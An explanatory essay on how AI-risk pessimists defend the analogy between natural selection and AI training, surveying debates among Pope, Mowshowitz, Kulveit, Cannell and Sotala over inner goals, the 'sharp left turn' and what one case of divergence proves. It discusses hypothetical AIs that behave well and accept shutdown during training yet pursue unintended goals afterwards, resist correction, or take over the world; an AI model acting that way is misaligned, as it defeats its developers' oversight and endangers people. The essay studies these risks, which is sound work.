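# How AI Pessimists Defend the Evolution Analogy

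## The analogy and the objections raised against it

The evolution analogy compares the training of artificial intelligence with natural selection, the process that produced human minds. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, yet people want many things besides descendants and often pursue them instead of having children. Some writers on the dangers of AI argue that a company may likewise train a system towards one goal and end up with a system that pursues another, and that the company may not find out until the system is powerful enough for the difference to matter.

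The best-known users of the analogy are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They are pessimists in that they think advanced AI built with present methods will probably have goals its makers did not intend, with disastrous results. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses evolution as a cautionary example. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* gives the heading for this discussion as "You Don't Get What You Train For". Critics of the analogy hold that little or nothing about AI follows from it.

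Critics of the analogy can still worry about AI. The alignment researcher Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, put the chance of doom at around 5%, which is much lower than Yudkowsky's estimate but still high by most other standards. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, agreed with Pope that evolution differs too much from the likely training of advanced AI to provide detailed lessons. He accepted the analogy only as an existence proof, a real case showing that something can happen, but was still mostly pessimistic for other reasons.

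### Outer optimizers and inner goals

Natural selection works on heritable differences. A gene variant becomes more common when its carriers leave more copies of it than the carriers of rival variants leave of theirs, and over many generations the variants that copy well come to dominate. Inclusive genetic fitness, a concept nobody had before the twentieth century, measures how well an organism's genes spread, counting the copies that relatives carry. Yudkowsky explained in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) that a sister counts for half because any variation in a person's genome has a 50% chance of appearing in hers.

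In AI, the corresponding process is gradient descent. A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. Large models have billions of them. Developers choose a measure of error, run the network on examples, and calculate which small change to each parameter would reduce the error. Gradient descent then moves all the parameters a little in that direction, replacing θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the parameters, L is the error and η is the step size. The developers specify the measure of error, but they do not write the resulting behaviour, let alone any goal behind it.

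Natural selection and gradient descent are both outer optimizers, processes that shape a mind from outside by favouring whatever scores well. What they produce may or may not pursue goals of its own. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in because a designer searched for a shape that would, but does not search for anything itself. Most organisms are similar; a plant runs on heuristics that selection has left in place. Humans, however, compare possible plans and pick the most promising one by some standard of their own. That standard is an inner goal, and it need not match the criterion of the process that produced them. If a neural network has an inner goal, it is whichever one happened to give good performance during training.

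A mismatch can go undetected for a long time. Hubinger and colleagues imagined an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. A rule that gave 1 for reaching anything red would produce identical rewards in those mazes, so good scores there cannot distinguish an agent that seeks doors from one that seeks red things. The two agents would behave differently in mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. Such mazes are off-distribution, meaning unlike the situations in which the agent learned. The red-seeking agent would still navigate them skillfully, but to the wrong place.

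Yudkowsky explains human desire similarly. An animal brain could not work out that eating fatty food in autumn would help the animal survive the winter, mate in spring and raise young in summer. Genes that made the taste of fat rewarding spread anyway, because the taste was immediate and reliably correlated with those later results. When our ancestors became able to reason about almost anything, they reasoned about how to get more of what already rewarded them. Yudkowsky thinks adding general reasoning to existing rewards was a far smaller change than rebuilding the brain around a concept of fitness.

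Sweeteners and contraception illustrate the analogy. In the ancestral environment, sweet foods had calories and sex led to children. Sucralose now provides sweetness with almost no calories, contraception allows sex without conception, and people enjoy both. Such examples were still in use in 2025, when the economist Robin Hanson, in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrased the core of the Yudkowsky and Soares book as the claim that someone who knew only how humans evolved would have had great trouble predicting ice cream, sucralose or sex with contraception.

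### The argument in premises

*Thou Art Godshatter* is an essay about human nature, and its argument does not depend on any claim about AI training. Fifteen years later, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares used the same history to make a forecast about AI, calling it his "central analogy". Neither essay numbers its steps, but together they supply the following argument.

1. Natural selection shaped the ancestors of human beings by one criterion, inclusive genetic fitness.
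2. The brains that resulted do not aim at fitness. They have many narrower drives, for food, sex, status, company and much else, and satisfying these went along with fitness in the ancestral environment.
3. While our ancestors could neither reason about fitness nor change their surroundings very much, the drives led to roughly the behaviour that a direct concern for fitness would have led to.
4. Humans then acquired general abilities. They became able to understand fitness and to pursue it deliberately, and on the whole they did not. They put the new abilities at the service of the old drives.
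5. Gradient descent also shapes a mind according to its measured performance, and more than one inner goal can give good performance in the situations that training covers.
6. An AI may therefore do well throughout training while having an inner goal that its makers did not intend, and the difference may appear only once the AI has abilities and options that it lacked before.

The first four premises concern biology. The fifth extends the argument to AI, and most of the dispute is about how similar evolution and AI training must be for that extension to hold.

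Writers also differ over how strong a conclusion they draw. Hubinger and colleagues did not expect the comparison to survive close scrutiny and offered it as "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)". Soares replaced the "may" of the sixth step with something near "will, by default", and gave a separate reason for doing so. He argued that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, because those lessons reflect how the world works, but that nothing comparable pulls an AI's goals towards the ones its developers prefer. Yudkowsky made a similar point in his 2022 list *AGI Ruin*, which Byrnes quotes: training corrects false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions, but it does not correct a goal that fits every tested case and no others. On this reading, the human case illustrates a general mechanism, and rebutting the illustration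 would not rebut the mechanism.

One argument in Yudkowsky's 2007 essay is awkward for his later use of the analogy, because it is close to what several critics now say. He wrote that selection did not produce creatures that care about fitness because evolution is stupid and cannot reorganize a design all at once. A human engineer, he said, would have seen the chance to write the goal in directly.

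### A jump in abilities and a change of goals

Soares drew two predictions from human evolution, and they are easy to run together.

One part of the analogy is about abilities. Evolution never selected our ancestors for rocket engineering, yet humans reached the Moon. Soares pointed out that a graph of the airspeed, altitude or carrying capacity animals achieve over time bends sharply when humans and their machines arrive. He expected some AI system to make a comparable leap into fields far from its training, which he called the "sharp left turn". An AI would not have to rewrite itself to make this leap. Soares noted that humans outstripped the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

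The other prediction, about goals, is that the good behaviour developers saw before the leap will not carry over when it comes. Soares imagined a team whose systems follow instructions, accept shutdown and answer moral questions correctly before the leap. He did not count such results as much evidence about what would follow it. He conceded that this leaves little to change sceptics' minds in advance, and called that inconvenient.

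Either prediction could be true without the other. Abilities might grow gradually in a system that has had the wrong goal all along, or leap suddenly in a system whose goals hold steady. Pope, for example, accepts that AI could improve very fast, either by doing AI research or by seeking out its own training data, and denies only that human evolution is evidence for this. Soares connects the predictions by arguing that the leap exposes a mismatch that had made no practical difference until then. Defenders of the analogy have focused mostly on the prediction about goals, which does not require the leap to be sudden.

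### Pope's two-level account of evolution

The most detailed criticism is based on how evolution relates to learning. Pope set it out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) and added to it in *My Objections*. Natural selection acts on the genome, and only indirectly on what a person knows or wants. The genome sets up a learning process: the layout of the brain, the rules by which connections between neurons change, and the circuits that register sugar as good or injury as bad. Learning within a lifetime then forms the person's knowledge and, in Pope's view, most of their values. Pope matched these parts to those of an AI system.

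| Function | In humans | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the learner has learned | Connections between neurons | Parameters |
| Applies it to the present situation | Activity of neurons | Activations, the network's momentary internal values |

Evolution works on the top row of this table, gradient descent on the middle one.

In most species, whatever an animal learns disappears when it dies, and the next generation starts again with a slightly different mix of genes. Pope assumed two learning updates a second over a generation of twenty years, which gives each human brain about 1.2 billion updates for a single step of natural selection. Culture let people pass on some of that learning. He calculated that even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as genetic change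 does. These are rough assumptions, but even if the result is a hundred times too high, culture would still be a thousand times faster.

Pope therefore explains the human leap by saying that brains had already been doing an enormous amount of learning, but most of it went to waste until culture preserved it. AI developers have no similar store of wasted learning to draw on, because they already use most of their computing power on one large training run instead of on millions of short-lived learners.

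This account also explains the ice cream example differently. People today learned what to like in modern surroundings, not on the African savannah. Their reward circuits respond to sugar and fat, so a child who finds ice cream rewarding will come to want it. Pope therefore described ancestral and modern humans as two separate training runs of the same learning system. The pessimists' argument depends on a single trained system that behaves differently after training than during it, and in his view human history does not provide one.

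### The five objections

Pope concluded that features specific to evolution explain the human case. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), he had already argued that selection could never have made our ancestors value inclusive genetic fitness, because none of them had the concept and selection needs variation to work on. He holds that if we understand what caused the divergence and find that AI training lacks it, the human case gives us no reason to expect a divergence in AI. Zvi Mowshowitz contested this inference in his *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*.

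Jacob Cannell denies that evolution failed to align humans. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he measured evolutionary success by the number of gene copies and put humans more than ten thousand times above a typical great ape species. He argues that a real failure would have led to extinction, and that we would see the ruins of other intelligent species that had stopped reproducing, but nobody has found any. His objection is hard to reconcile with Pope's, because Pope accepts that human values are almost entirely misaligned with fitness and claims only that the reasons are specific to evolution.

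Another objection concerns bandwidth, the amount of information an outer optimizer can put into a mind. Natural selection can shape a brain only through the genome, which has far fewer parameters than a modern neural network, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter at every step. Critics conclude that developers can shape an AI's goals far more precisely than selection could shape ours.

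Pope also argued that individual human learning is a closer natural comparison for AI training than evolution is, because learning and training both act directly on the thing that thinks and wants. Human learning also offers billions of cases to study, whereas our species evolved only once. In 2022 he gave human learning about 60% of the weight among his sources of evidence on how training shapes goals, and human evolution about 4%, though he later moved much of the weight to results from machine learning.

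The remaining objection is that engineers choose what to aim for and correct what goes wrong, while evolution does neither. Some critics therefore prefer a comparison with selective breeding. Byrnes lists tools that evolution lacked: tests in a closed environment before release, methods for inspecting a network's internal workings, and supervision while the system runs. Soares granted in 2022 that people who can foresee the difficulty and adjust how they train a system have a better chance than natural selection had, but no proposal at the time made him hopeful.

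## What one case of divergence can prove

Many pessimists defend the evolution analogy by using it only as an existence proof, which they argue does not require evolution to resemble AI training in detail. A single death from a drug disproves a manufacturer's claim that it is harmless, even if nobody knows how many other patients would die. On this argument, humans likewise disprove the general rule that whatever a process selects for X will want X. Cannell denies that humans diverged from what evolution selected for, while *A lot of people want kids*, a page of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, argues that they did. The logic of the defence is the same whoever is right.

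A critic can easily give up the general rule and defend a narrower one, that whatever *gradient descent* trains for X will want X. Humans are not a counterexample to this rule, because gradient descent did not make them. The pessimist can then ask why the narrower rule should hold when the broader one failed. Pope tries to answer this with his two-level account of evolution. Merely observing that evolution and AI training differ does not answer it, because any two processes differ in some way and most differences have no bearing on goals.

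### The weak claim and the strong claim

Pessimists draw a weak and a strong conclusion from the human case. The weak one is that a mind can come to want something other than what its outer optimizer selected for, so anyone who says a particular training method avoids this has to show why. The strong one is that divergence will happen unless someone finds a way to prevent it.

Hubinger and colleagues made the weak claim, with reservations, and Byrnes accepts only that claim. Soares makes the strong one. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* lays out the inference behind it: in the one known case of a process creating general intelligence, the intelligence did not end up with the process's target, and "Therefore, alignment doesn't happen by default." That sentence is ambiguous. One counterexample establishes it if it means that good results are not guaranteed without effort, but not if it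 means that we should normally expect bad results.

*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy*, a critic's response to the 2025 book, attributes the strong claim to Yudkowsky and Soares and describes the comparison with natural selection as their primary argument for it. If that is right, their argument has a serious problem. But they have other grounds for the claim, chiefly that many different goals fit the same training results and that nothing in training favours the intended one. The strong claim could be true on those grounds even if human history did nothing to support it.

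One case provides almost no information about how often divergence occurs. Suppose a statistician considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely for how often selection produces minds that want something other than what it selected for. She then learns that one trial ended in divergence. Her estimate of the chance of divergence in the next trial rises from one half to two thirds, but her central 95% interval for the rate still runs from about 0.16 to 0.99. Even this calculation favors the analogy, because it assumes that evolution and AI training are two draws from the same population, which critics deny.

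It is also unclear what should count as a trial. In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* (2023), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that evolution kept brains mostly aligned in every species except ours. By that count, there is one failure among a vast number of successes. A pessimist would answer that an animal that cannot reason about fitness or change its surroundings much has had no chance to reveal a mismatch, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of alignment. If only generally intelligent species count, there has been one trial, and it ended in divergence.

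In *Evolution Solved Alignment*, Cannell points to the missing ruins of other intelligent species. Their absence counts against frequent failure only if such species arose, and we have no evidence that any did. We would find no ruins if failures were rare, but also if hardly any such species had arisen.

### The exchange between Mowshowitz and Pope

Mowshowitz defended a position between the weak claim and the strong one. He argued only that human evolution should change our estimates of what AI will be like, not that it settles the question. He objected to Pope's inference that if we know what caused the human leap, and AI development lacks that cause, then evolution has no place in forecasts of AI progress, even as an illustration. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, gave Pope's essay first prize in a 2023 contest, and the prize prompted both Mowshowitz and Kulveit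 to reply.

Pope had illustrated the argument with a story about car makers. Their prototypes are still weak, and none has caught fire. Someone warns that more powerful versions will tend to explode, because the cars of an earlier company, EVO-Inc., sometimes did. Investigators then discover that insane space clowns ran EVO-Inc. and used armed landmines as hubcaps. Pope argued that other car makers can learn almost nothing from this except not to do the same. EVO-Inc.'s crash data could even mislead a firm into putting armour between the driver and the wheels, which would do nothing to stop a fuel tank from igniting.

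Mowshowitz objected to the story even on its own terms, replying that if a major corporation had fitted landmines as hubcaps and still come to dominate the market, that would be valuable information about whether to trust corporations to notice obvious dangers. Pope answered that he had put space clowns in charge of EVO-Inc. to exclude this inference. The company failed because of the clowns, not because of greed or naive optimism, which other firms might share. The story cannot settle the dispute in any case, because Pope stipulated that EVO-Inc. and the other car makers have nothing relevant in common, and he and Mowshowitz disagree about whether the same is true of natural selection and gradient descent.

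Forecasters often reason from a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the new one. They usually know something about what caused the past cases, and those causes seldom apply exactly to the new case. Mowshowitz also argued that if this were enough to discard a case, we would have to discard most arguments of this type, and he did not see sceptics applying the standard anywhere else. Pope replied that most pairs of facts have no bearing on each other. For example, the dust on his pillow is no guide to North Korea's nuclear weapons programme. This is true but does little to support his position, since natural selection and gradient descent at least both produce minds by favouring good performance.

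Mowshowitz argued mainly from a counterfactual in which civilization took millions of years to develop, ability grew steadily without a leap, and people consciously worked mostly for their genetic fitness. He thought it would be crazy for anyone who saw such a history not to change their beliefs about AI at all, so the history we actually have must be some evidence too.

This argument relies on a sound principle, that a rational person's estimate before looking equals the average of the estimates she might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If one observation would lower the estimate, the alternative has to raise it. But the principle fixes only the direction of the change, and the size depends on how likely the reassuring observation was beforehand. Pope and Mowshowitz disagreed completely about that likelihood. Pope called the imagined world nearly impossible and said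 it would contradict almost all of his models of how optimizing processes gain abilities. Mowshowitz thought he could easily write a novel set in such a world, where culture had always honoured people who maximized their fitness, but being able to write the novel is weak evidence that the world could have existed.

Even if humans had turned out to maximize fitness, that might not have been reassuring. Genes correspond roughly to an AI's parameters. If selection had produced people who cared only about preserving their genes, one might fear that training would produce AIs that care only about preserving their parameters, which would give them a reason to resist correction. This objection depends on which features of the two processes are compared. Developers reward behaviour and do not reward parameters for lasting. If the imagined history shows that minds come to want whatever they are selected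 for, it is good news for developers who select for the right thing.

### Two causal graphs

In a long comment on Mowshowitz's response, Pope put the disagreement in terms of probabilities. He took Soares to believe that some general factor in optimization causes sharp left turns, and that the human sharp left turn was almost certain if the factor exists and almost impossible if it does not. Human history would then be very strong evidence for the factor. Pope himself thinks the human sharp left turn was almost certain even without a general factor, because of how evolution works. If so, it would have happened either way and is no evidence for the factor.

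These likelihoods concern the sharp left turn, not how likely human goals were to depart from fitness. Pope made a separate argument about goals in the original essay, where he called the near-total mismatch an "easily predicted consequence" of having natural selection on one level and learning on another. The two arguments have the same form, but the first depends on facts about wasted learning and the second on the fact that reward circuits contain no reference to fitness.

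Evolution and AI development have some causes in common, such as the laws of physics, and Pope did not claim otherwise. He recommended drawing a causal graph for each, with arrows running from causes to their effects. He would then use what happened in evolution to revise the evolution graph, and carry over the revisions to any causes that also appear in the AI graph. When he did this, the AI graph hardly changed.

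One of Pope's examples starts from the fact that a stronger optimizer running for more steps makes more progress. In the AI graph this predicts continued progress as computing power grows, but in the evolution graph it predicts a leap, because the arrival of culture released what Pope estimates was about a billion times more effective optimization in a short period. Another example is the hypothesis that agents trained by reward simply do what they learned to do, "without any weirdness". Pope thinks this is false, though closer to the truth than most people in the debate suppose. If true, it would be mostly good news for AI, but it would still predict a large difference between ancestral and modern human behaviour, since ancestral and modern people learned from different experiences. Someone who starts with this benign hypothesis already expects what happened to humans, so the human case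 gives them no reason to abandon it.

Mowshowitz replied that he more or less believes the hypothesis, as he understands "weirdness", but does not find it benign, because a capable system in a new situation may do things nobody wanted without behaving strangely by its own standards. He also held that differences between two causal graphs make one case less relevant to the other, but not irrelevant.

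Pope's graphs at least make the defence more precise. A pessimist who appeals to human history has to name a cause that appears in both graphs and has a harmful effect in both. Pope reported that people often respond to his argument by trying to rescue the analogy by changing what corresponds to what, for instance comparing evolution to the programmers instead of to gradient descent. He thinks this repeats the mistake, because the reasons programmers choose a training method are nothing like the reasons selection favours a gene.

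Mowshowitz's other criticism was that Pope's conditions for repeating the human case were absurdly strict. According to Pope, for a sharp left turn to happen for the same reasons it did in human evolution, a developer would have to deliberately create an inner learning process whose objective doesn't mention human values, give it billions of times as much optimization power as the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. Mowshowitz questioned why any of this was necessary, since an inner optimizer could do harm even if nobody meant to create it, and it would only need to be better than the outer process at the tasks that matter, not billions of times more powerful. Pope replied that his list covered only sharp left turns with the same causes as the human one, not AI failures in general.

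An existence proof shows that at least one route leads to a bad result, and closing that route does not close any others. But a pessimist who then argues for a different route needs evidence about that route, and the fact that evolution reached a similar result is not enough.

Pope uses existence proofs himself when he thinks the causes match. Mowshowitz had observed that Pope often cites parallels between humans and AI as grounds for optimism, and Pope defended doing so with brains. He noted that brains learn without gradient descent, so other learning rules must work well, at least in brain-like systems. He also noted that brains learn from far less data than GPT-4 needed, so more data-efficient designs must be possible. Like the weak claim, both inferences use the human case to show that something is possible, and neither depends on how often it happens.

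### How much the human case should change an estimate

An example with invented numbers shows how Mowshowitz can be right that there is evidence while Pope is right that there is little. Let T be the hypothesis that some general tendency, shared by natural selection and gradient descent, makes minds diverge from what their outer optimizer selected for, and suppose that T would make divergence certain. Before thinking about humans at all, someone gives T a probability of 0.30. Let q be the probability that humans would have diverged even if T were false, for reasons peculiar to evolution. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of T once we see that humans diverged is

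P(T | divergence) = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70q)

If q is 0.5, this comes to 0.30/0.65, or 0.46. If q is 0.98, it comes to 0.30/0.986, or 0.304.

| Chance of human divergence if T is false (q) | Chance beforehand of finding humans who pursue fitness | Probability of T after seeing divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| 0.98 | 0.014 | 0.304 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 |

The middle column bears on Mowshowitz's counterfactual. Finding that humans pursued fitness would have reduced the probability of T to zero, because T makes divergence certain. That would have been a dramatic change, as he supposed. But when q is 0.98, the chance of finding such humans was only 1.4%, so finding that humans diverged raises the probability of T by less than half a percentage point. The human case is no evidence at all only when q is exactly 1, so the title of Pope's essay is a slight overstatement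 even if he is right about evolution. If T made divergence only probable, the evidence would be weaker in every row.

In a later comment, Mowshowitz agreed that if evolution was sufficiently bound to turn out as it did, nobody should cite the outcome as evidence, and the discussion should move to the mechanisms that made it inevitable. He added that people mention evolution because most of them do not find those mechanisms obvious until they have seen the result, and that the argument would look like a giant leap without the example. This is a reasonable defence of the analogy as a way of explaining an idea, but it is a smaller claim than the one he began with.

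A high value of q barely changes the estimate that other considerations had produced. Someone who had already given T a probability of 0.90, perhaps on Soares's other grounds, would finish at 0.902. If Pope's argument succeeds, it removes one reason for pessimism but gives no reason for optimism. The general rule would still be refuted, because humans did diverge, whatever the cause.

### Kulveit's doubts about the cultural explanation

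Pope's argument about the leap depends entirely on q being close to 1. He is confident that it is, because he thinks the leap happened when culture began to preserve what individuals learned, which had always been lost when they died. Kulveit judged this account to be somewhere between "speculative" and "wrong".

Kulveit's first objection is that animals had many ways around the genetic bottleneck long before humans appeared. Parents teach and their young imitate them, hormones and conditions in the womb shape offspring before birth, and beavers leave dams behind. He gave most attention to mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another animal perform it. About 10% of the neurons in two regions of the monkey cortex do this. Kulveit thinks this looks like a high-capacity channel through which the young can copy their parents' behaviour. If evolution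 had already built such a channel, it is suspicious that animals would have missed an enormous benefit from using it.

In Kulveit's alternative account, culture is a second evolutionary process. Practices and ideas spread from brain to brain, and once each one is passed on more than once on average, they multiply and compete much as genes do, only faster. Through this process, humans acquired fire, flexible language and the division of labour. A particular discovery may have set it off, rather than an increase in the capacity to transmit information. Kulveit imagined a world in which an ancestor can cast a spell that raises fitness by 50% by repeating a certain string of 128 bits. Any ancestor has enough memory to hold the string, but nothing changes until one of them stumbles on it, which sets off a large and sudden change.

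If human history was like that, a small discovery might still set off a leap in AI, even though developers have no large store of wasted learning to release. Kulveit did not claim to know that it would. He argued that we do not understand the human case well enough to rule it out, so Pope's first condition, that we know the cause, is not met and his conclusion does not follow. The evidence may also be hard to recover. Human genes have been adapting to culture for some ten thousand generations, so it is risky to infer that what is unusual about people now started the process. Kulveit gave the example of chihuahuas, which differ greatly from wolves, but not because their ancestors had a surplus of loyalty and harmlessness waiting to be used.

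Some readers of Kulveit's post disagreed. One argued that none of his non-genetic channels can carry much general knowledge about the world without symbolic language, so the comparison with beavers and monkeys leaves out what matters. Kulveit replied that language is exactly the sort of innovation that could arrive suddenly. Another reader claimed that Neanderthal stone tools did not advance in about 500,000 years, while our own species' technology has accelerated, and took this as evidence of a dramatic increase in how much culture could transmit. That fits Pope's account fairly well. A third thought that early *Homo sapiens* was only moderately more capable than its relatives and placed the real break at the start of farming, around 12,000 years ago. A commenter on Pope's essay had similarly asked why, if culture explains the first jump, complex agricultural societies later raced ahead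 of other human groups that also had culture.

None of this is specialist testimony, and Kulveit disclaimed expertise in human evolution. Still, people who cannot agree on when the leap happened have probably not settled what caused it. To estimate the effect of this uncertainty with the formula above, suppose T is now a general tendency towards sudden leaps, with a prior probability of 0.30. Someone is 60% confident in Pope's explanation, under which the human leap had a probability of 0.98 without T, and thinks that if he is wrong, the leap had a probability of 0.5 without T. Her overall q is 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.788, and the probability of T rises to 0.35. That is more than Pope would allow, but hardly enough to base a forecast on.

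Kulveit's reply gives less support to the prediction about goals. Pope's explanation of why people do not pursue fitness requires only that genes lay down reward circuits and that people learn in changing surroundings, so it would work equally well if culture had begun with a lucky discovery. Kulveit called the relation between genes and brains a reasonably good parallel to an outer optimizer and the inner one it produces. But he shared Pope's scepticism about drawing strong conclusions from human evolution, including conclusions about sudden leaps.

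## Whether human evolution counts as a failure of alignment

Some critics deny that human evolution is a case of failed alignment, which it must be to serve as an existence proof. Cannell argues that natural selection succeeded with humans, because there are now so many of them. The writer Kaj Sotala argues that fitness was never the target, so people who neglect it are not examples of failed alignment. If either is right, pessimists cannot use the example, however closely natural selection resembles gradient descent.

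### Success measured by numbers

Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that only extinction would have been a real failure, and that humans have multiplied instead. He accuses Soares of the "naive engineer fallacy", which means criticizing one detail of a design while ignoring how well the whole design performs.

People do not consciously calculate how to spread their genes. Cannell thinks a brain running on 20 watts would have done this badly, and that a collection of indirect drives works better. Those drives fail in many individuals, but selection requires some failures, since a population in which everyone reproduced equally would not evolve. He adds that a few people do try to have as many descendants as possible, and that their genes would become more common if the indirect drives weakened too much.

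In the 2023 dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, Cannell debated the forum writer TekhneMakre and reduced the argument to two steps. First, for about 10,000 years, people have reshaped the world towards whatever human brains aim at. Second, the resulting world scores very high on fitness, so any gap between those aims and fitness must have had little effect.

However, a species' abundance is a poor guide to what its members want. *The Selfish Machine*, an academic paper on natural selection and AI, puts humans and their livestock at more than 96% of the total mass of mammals. One reader of Cannell's post proposed measuring a species' success by its total mass and noted that only cattle beat humans. Cattle are numerous because people breed them for food, so their numbers do not show that cows want descendants more than deer do. TekhneMakre similarly argued that people did not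 necessarily develop technology to spread their genes. Technology gives them the power to do many things, and a larger population has so far been one result.

Cannell's argument also explains why brains do not have fitness as a goal, rather than showing that they do. A commenter on his post distinguished the claim that a system trained for X will not necessarily want X from the claim that it will fail catastrophically to bring X about. The word "misaligned" covers both. Humans are an example of the first but, so far, not of the second. The weak version of the existence proof requires only the first.

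Cannell disputes even that, saying that a Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin wanted fitness as explicitly as anyone could before biologists had the concept. That is a fair description of the Sumerian, but it does not fit most people who have the concept. Most men who know that donating sperm would spread their genes with little effort don't do it. Cannell cites the few who go to great lengths to donate as evidence for his view, but they stand out because they are rare.

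### The number of genes and their share

TekhneMakre's first objection was that Cannell had measured the wrong thing. Natural selection favours genes that increase their share of the gene pool, whether or not the total number of genes grows. Yudkowsky had made the distinction in *Thou Art Godshatter*, where he pointed out that chimpanzees share 95% of a person's genes but are not close kin for the purposes of selection, because only the variation within a breeding population matters.

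TekhneMakre's example was a gene that helps its carriers reproduce a little more than their neighbours, but each copy makes the whole species reproduce a little less. Suppose that each animal without the gene leaves 1 − 0.1p offspring, where p is the share of the population that carries it, and each carrier leaves 5% more than that. Carriers always leave more offspring than non-carriers, so selection spreads the gene from 1% of the population to 99% in about 190 generations. Once every animal has it, each leaves 0.945 offspring, so the population shrinks by 5.5% a generation and may go extinct.

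The peacock's tail works on a similar principle. AI Frontiers mentions it alongside sucralose to explain how hard the results of evolution are to predict, but only sucralose illustrates a departure from fitness. A tail that makes peacocks easier for predators to catch can still spread if peahens prefer it, so it is an ordinary product of selection for relative advantage.

Cannell replied that selection also operates on larger groups, and that organisms have evolved defences against genes that spread at their expense. TekhneMakre accepted that selection between species exists but held that nearly all the selection that produced humans took place within the gene pool. TekhneMakre added that misalignment would be impossible by definition if one could pick an extreme result and then declare that the process had been optimizing for it all along.

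TekhneMakre has the better case on the biology. But shares of a gene pool always add up to one, so a species as a whole cannot succeed or fail by TekhneMakre's measure. That measure applies to genes and individuals, while Cannell's applies to species, and much of their dispute comes from each using the unit that suits their conclusion. Both measures have a parallel in AI. Developers ultimately care about what happens to humanity, which is more like Cannell's total. Training, however, keeps whichever changes improve measured performance, and TekhneMakre argued that this day-to-day criterion is the one to compare with natural selection. That seems right if the question is where a mind's goals come from.

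### What Cannell would count as failure

Cannell's standard for success is less demanding than the word suggests. In the comment thread *Evolution has succeeded at aligning homo sapiens brains to date*, he told a critic that failure means extinction or a population close to zero. He would still count the survival of perhaps a few million people, in biological bodies or detailed simulations, as a partial success. By this standard, a fall from eight billion people to eight million, a loss of 99.9%, would not refute his claim.

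His critic guessed that even if people manage to control superintelligent AI, the future will contain about 1% of what it could by evolution's criterion, and that by the same reasoning an AI might leave about 1% of what humans value. Cannell replied that nobody would say a person with $100 billion had failed at getting rich just because a fortune of $100 trillion is conceivable. He added that Yudkowsky and his colleagues predict that AI will kill everyone, which is a different forecast from losing 99% of what the future might have held.

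He is right about the difference, because a future that realizes only one per cent of an enormous potential could still be very good for the people in it, and nobody has to die for the rest to go unrealized. But a future in which almost everybody dies would meet his standard as easily as one in which humanity merely grows less than it might have. So human history can support his argument only against forecasts of extinction, and he attaches a condition even to that.

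Cannell's argument depends on how many AIs hold power. He reasons that a population can serve fitness well even when nearly every member does not, because individual departures average out, and he expects power to be similarly spread over many AIs. He concedes that the comparison would fail if the first sufficiently capable AI took over the world. He likens this to one medieval person gaining control of everything by magic, and gives only a 50% to 90% chance that the resulting world would still score reasonably well on fitness. He calls the corresponding risk from AI high.

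Averaging across a population removes only the departures that differ between individuals, so it does not remove a liking for sweetness that everyone shares. AIs that are copies of one model, or are trained in similar ways, could also share an unintended goal, so having many of them might not help.

### Sotala's account of what selection favours

Sotala objects to the argument's first premise, that natural selection shaped humans by the single criterion of inclusive genetic fitness. He argues that selection favours particular traits, such as thick fur in a cold climate, and that fitness measures how strongly it favours them.

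He illustrates this with a breeder who likes pale moths. The breeder owns 100 moths, and the variant for paleness makes up 60% of the copies of the colour gene. He breeds from all the pale moths, three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. If every moth he chooses contributes 100 reproductive cells, each copy of the pale variant leaves 45 copies on average, and each copy of the dark one leaves 32.5. Those numbers are the variants' fitness, but the breeder was selecting for colour. Sotala thinks we should still describe this as selection for colour when birds do the selecting by eating the moths they can see.

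The traits that selection favours also change over time. Pollution made dark moths harder to see in English cities, so they became common, and the pale ones returned when the air cleared. Bacteria can gain from producing a toxin and its antidote, but once all their rivals are immune, making the toxin wastes energy. Strains without the toxin take over, then strains without the antidote, and eventually the toxin becomes useful again. An AI developer, by contrast, can reward the same thing throughout training.

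Sotala also denies that contraception broke a link between human desires and children. People want sex, but they also want to have children and look after them, and have always weighed these desires against others. Foragers limited their families by infanticide and neglect long before modern contraception. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, researchers recorded 54 such deaths in 141 births. Farmers, who can use children's labour, have larger families. If people with small families today are weighing the same desires in new circumstances, then human goals have been fairly stable, which Sotala takes as weak evidence that an AI trained to care about human values would keep caring about them.

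One commenter accepted most of these facts but denied that they damage the analogy. The commenter argued that the objective often changes in reinforcement learning too, where a system learns from rewards for its actions, and gave the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. A tactic may earn rewards against weak opponents early in training but stop earning them once every opponent has learned to defend against it. Sotala answered that AlphaGo always received its reward for winning, whereas the bacteria are more like a program that trainers reward for winning, then for losing, then for winning again.

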